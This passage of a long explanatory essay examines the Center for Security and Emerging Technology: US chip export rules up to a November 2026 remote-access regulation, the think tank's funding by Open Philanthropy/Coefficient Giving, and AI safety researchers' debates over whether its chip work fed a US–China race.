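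Beijing's refusal supports the NSC's view that China meant to replace American chips whatever Washington did. A defender of the Treasury could reply that by 2026 it was too late to tell, because Beijing had learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Huang still thinks the United States should compete for the market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that conceding it was "a disservice to our country".

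Washington has since tightened the rules again, with a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). It mainly targets remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing system that Biden introduced in his last days in office and Trump never enforced.

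Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the rule's text to the NSC and the Treasury, the department that had argued hardest against the original controls.

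## How people who work on AI safety regard CSET

Jacobin treated CSET as the work of people who fear advanced AI, but those people disagree about whether it has helped. Some value it for getting policymakers in Washington to listen to them. Others think it has done little about the worst risks, or that its chip research made an arms race, one of those risks, more likely.

### Why the funder chose a security think tank

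Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because it feared that pursuing technological superiority would make AI accidents and arms races more likely. It classed arms races as emergent effects, which no government intends but which come from governments reacting to one another. Another example is a "use it or lose it" first strike, where a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Having better technology than a rival doesn't protect a country from accidents or emergent effects. Open Philanthropy took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a paper by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who is also on CSET's list of small donors.

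Officials who overrated superiority would need advisers who understood these dangers, and they were most likely to listen to someone with a background like theirs. Matheny came from the intelligence services, but he had also worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research into cell-grown meat. Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider put to Toner his theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He said the funders had given little thought to the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them.

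Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. In his 2020 review, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he named CSET as a grantee that trains and advises governments on issues such as great-power technology competition. He also listed work he had found helpful, including Khan's analysis of the chip supply chain, CSET's newsletter and a 2019 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on how rival powers might cooperate on AI. He suspected that such work had improved the odds of a good outcome from AI, though presumably by very little in each case, and he usually couldn't rule out that it had done harm.

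Muehlhauser called this last problem "sign uncertainty". He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an expected benefit of 40 units. If half of that 40% were instead a chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit would be zero, even if the grantee did everything it promised. Chip controls are open to the same doubt. They might give safety researchers more time by slowing one of the two leading countries, or they might make both governments less careful.

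Coefficient Giving, which funded CSET's launch, has since claimed little credit for what CSET is best known for. Its appeal to other donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), credits CSET with public dashboards and datasets on AI investment, chips and governance. The appeal doesn't mention the chip controls or the alumni in government, although preparing people for policy jobs was one of CSET's founding goals. Its examples of developing talent are scholarships, online courses and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, also uses MATS as an example of successful early funding in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). MATS's first grant, in 2019, was $250,000, less than half a percent of the five-year grant that launched CSET.

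The omission may mean little, because an appeal to donors gives examples rather than a full record. The funder may also be unsure that the controls did good, or may not want to confirm its critics' account of its influence. Its public position on competition has moved closer to Washington's. In 2019 it warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI". The two views are compatible, but officials who want to outpace China will find the second much easier to use.

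### What safety-minded people gained in Washington

Supporters mostly value CSET for access. It gave people who worried about AI a respectable place to work on security policy alongside former intelligence officers and Pentagon officials, and several of them went on to senior jobs. Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, a much larger think tank that has long worked for the Pentagon. Chhabra now works on national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while still at CSET.

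Toner also thinks CSET changed how other think tanks work. She told ChinaTalk that RAND now has a huge programme on emerging technology and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies does more translation and data visualisation, both of which were central to CSET's model. CSET's founder runs RAND, which makes RAND's growth weaker evidence that other think tanks imitated CSET.

The jobs alone don't show what people did about safety once they had them. RAND has taken up work close to the concerns of Coefficient Giving, which has paid it to study how to protect the trained weights of AI models from theft. Chhabra is best known for the chip controls, which an official could support without worrying about an AI catastrophe.

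Nuño Sempere, a researcher who evaluates charities and makes forecasts, asked in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (June 2021) whether CSET's work would calm or amplify an arms race. He reviewed seven testimonies to Congress and its commissions, although two of the witnesses had listed other employers, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He found the testimony mostly careful and nuanced. He thought it was unlikely to have done harm, because the Trump administration had seemed likely to punish China anyway, but he couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy.

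Sempere also noticed that CSET had grown quickly because it didn't look for effective altruists when hiring. The drawback was that its recruits might not share longtermists' priorities. He worried about partisanship too, because CSET's support for openness and for admitting Chinese talent put it on one side of an argument between the political parties.

Sempere's overall verdict was favourable, but it relied on Open Philanthropy's decision to keep funding CSET. Without that, he wrote, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable but would have been "fairly uncertain" that it was a good bet compared with others. His verdict therefore partly reflects the funder's own opinion and is not fully independent support for the grant.

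### How much of its work concerns catastrophic risk

A pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety charities each year for donors described CSET in 2019, 2020 and 2021 as mainly focused on near-term issues. The reviewer discussed two CSET papers in 2020, both about American competition with China, and 14 in 2021, on subjects such as disinformation, the Chinese military and where AI researchers want to live. Three of the 14 were introductions to AI safety by Tim Rudner and Toner, which the reviewer considered very basic. Zachary Arnold and Toner had also written about AI accidents, linking ideas from AI safety to dangers policymakers could already see.

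The reviewer had a point about depth, but these papers were written for officials, most of whom were new to the ideas. The 2021 list also left out Khan's report on the chip supply chain, which was published during the period under review and probably influenced policy more than the other 14 combined. If a close reader of AI safety research could leave it out, chip controls can't yet have been an obvious part of the field's agenda.

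CSET's best-known safety paper, *Decoding Intentions*, became famous because of a quarrel. In the paper, published in October 2023, Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was costly signals, which are promises or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down. One of their examples was Anthropic, which had held back Claude until another company released a similar product. They contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off at other companies.

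Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that the paper could harm the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended it as academic work. On 17 November the board, including Toner, fired Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. Toner later said that Altman had misled other directors in order to push her out over the paper. She also said that the board had already been discussing whether to fire him, so although the paper made a bad relationship worse, it doesn't explain the firing by itself.

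Toner has since moved CSET closer to the subjects that AI safety researchers care about most. She told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. CSET had worked on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on what happens as developers make models larger, but it had not done much on AGI. Toner was hiring someone to study frontier AI, the most capable systems, because existing models had come close enough to the hypothetical ones for CSET to base its research on evidence.

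In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on whether AI could automate AI research and so speed up its own development, and it planned to publish a paper afterward. It also published a toolkit for managing biological risks from AI. Toner said the debate had focused too narrowly on controlling the models themselves, and the toolkit listed other steps governments could take. CSET's donors include the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has given between $200,000 and $499,999.

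### Whether its chip work fed a race

Sempere thought CSET's research on chips and immigration looked positive, but noted that it accepted the framing of an "AI race" between the United States and China. Effective altruists argued over this framing after November 2024, when a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some wondered whether their movement had helped bring this about.

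In that online discussion, one participant remembered CSET under Matheny as "very anti-escalatory" towards China. The participant said that its early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed, and that effective altruists took part because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Another replied that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness and that everything he had read about them was motivated by beating China in AI, but he credited Toner with arguing against hawkish views.

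The first participant then conceded that the controls were harder to defend than the rest of CSET's work, but said some supporters had liked them because they set China back without directly speeding up American AI. A country can try to stay ahead by building faster or by slowing its rival, and only building faster directly shortens the time left for safety research. But a rival that feels under attack may build faster too, and may be less willing to negotiate limits later.

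Another commenter skimmed two testimonies CSET gave to the commission. They struck him as vaguely favourable to a race, but he found no claim that clearly encouraged one. These are the opinions and memories of a few people who chose to comment, so they don't show what AI safety researchers as a group think of CSET.

One of their explanations, if true, would undercut the case for placing people in government. A participant suspected that effective altruists had become more hawkish after moving to Washington, where it puts a person at a disadvantage to believe both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. If so, the people whom Open Philanthropy hoped would moderate the security establishment may have adopted its views instead. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence beyond impressions, and CSET also hired many people who were already part of that establishment.

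Toner would probably say that the safety community misunderstood how security officials saw China. She told ChinaTalk that when she entered the field around 2017, people in AI would give technical reasons why there was no race with China. Security officials regarded these arguments as irrelevant because they were already preparing for a much wider competition in which AI was a small part. This makes it less likely that CSET started the rivalry, but CSET's chip research may still have given officials a more effective way to pursue it.

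### The complaint that the network has too much power

Other critics think safety-minded people have too much influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET. The critics in Politico's article feared that these specialists would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also feared rules that would protect leading companies from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of the leading companies, and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

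Horizon's defenders replied that host offices choose their own fellows, and that scientists paid by outside organisations have worked in Congress for decades. Berger and Oehlsen defend the funder more broadly, saying that it deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with one another. They cite two studies on AI and biological weapons, both by groups the funder had supported. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack.

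That is better evidence against the charge that the funder buys particular conclusions than against the charge that it chooses the subject, since both groups were studying catastrophic risk. The funder's size makes this matter more. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors to the field, gives Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety as $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, another large donor, gave $60 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving tells potential donors that the field's funding is concentrated in its hands and that others could correct its blind spots. It also concedes that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give.

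People who work on AI safety complain that CSET writes too little about catastrophe, which makes it an awkward example for Politico's critics. Most of its staff don't expect AGI soon, and much of its work is on present-day subjects such as immigration and military contracts. The critics have a stronger case about careers. Chhabra went from CSET to the White House, where he helped design the chip controls, and then to Anthropic, which has publicly supported them.
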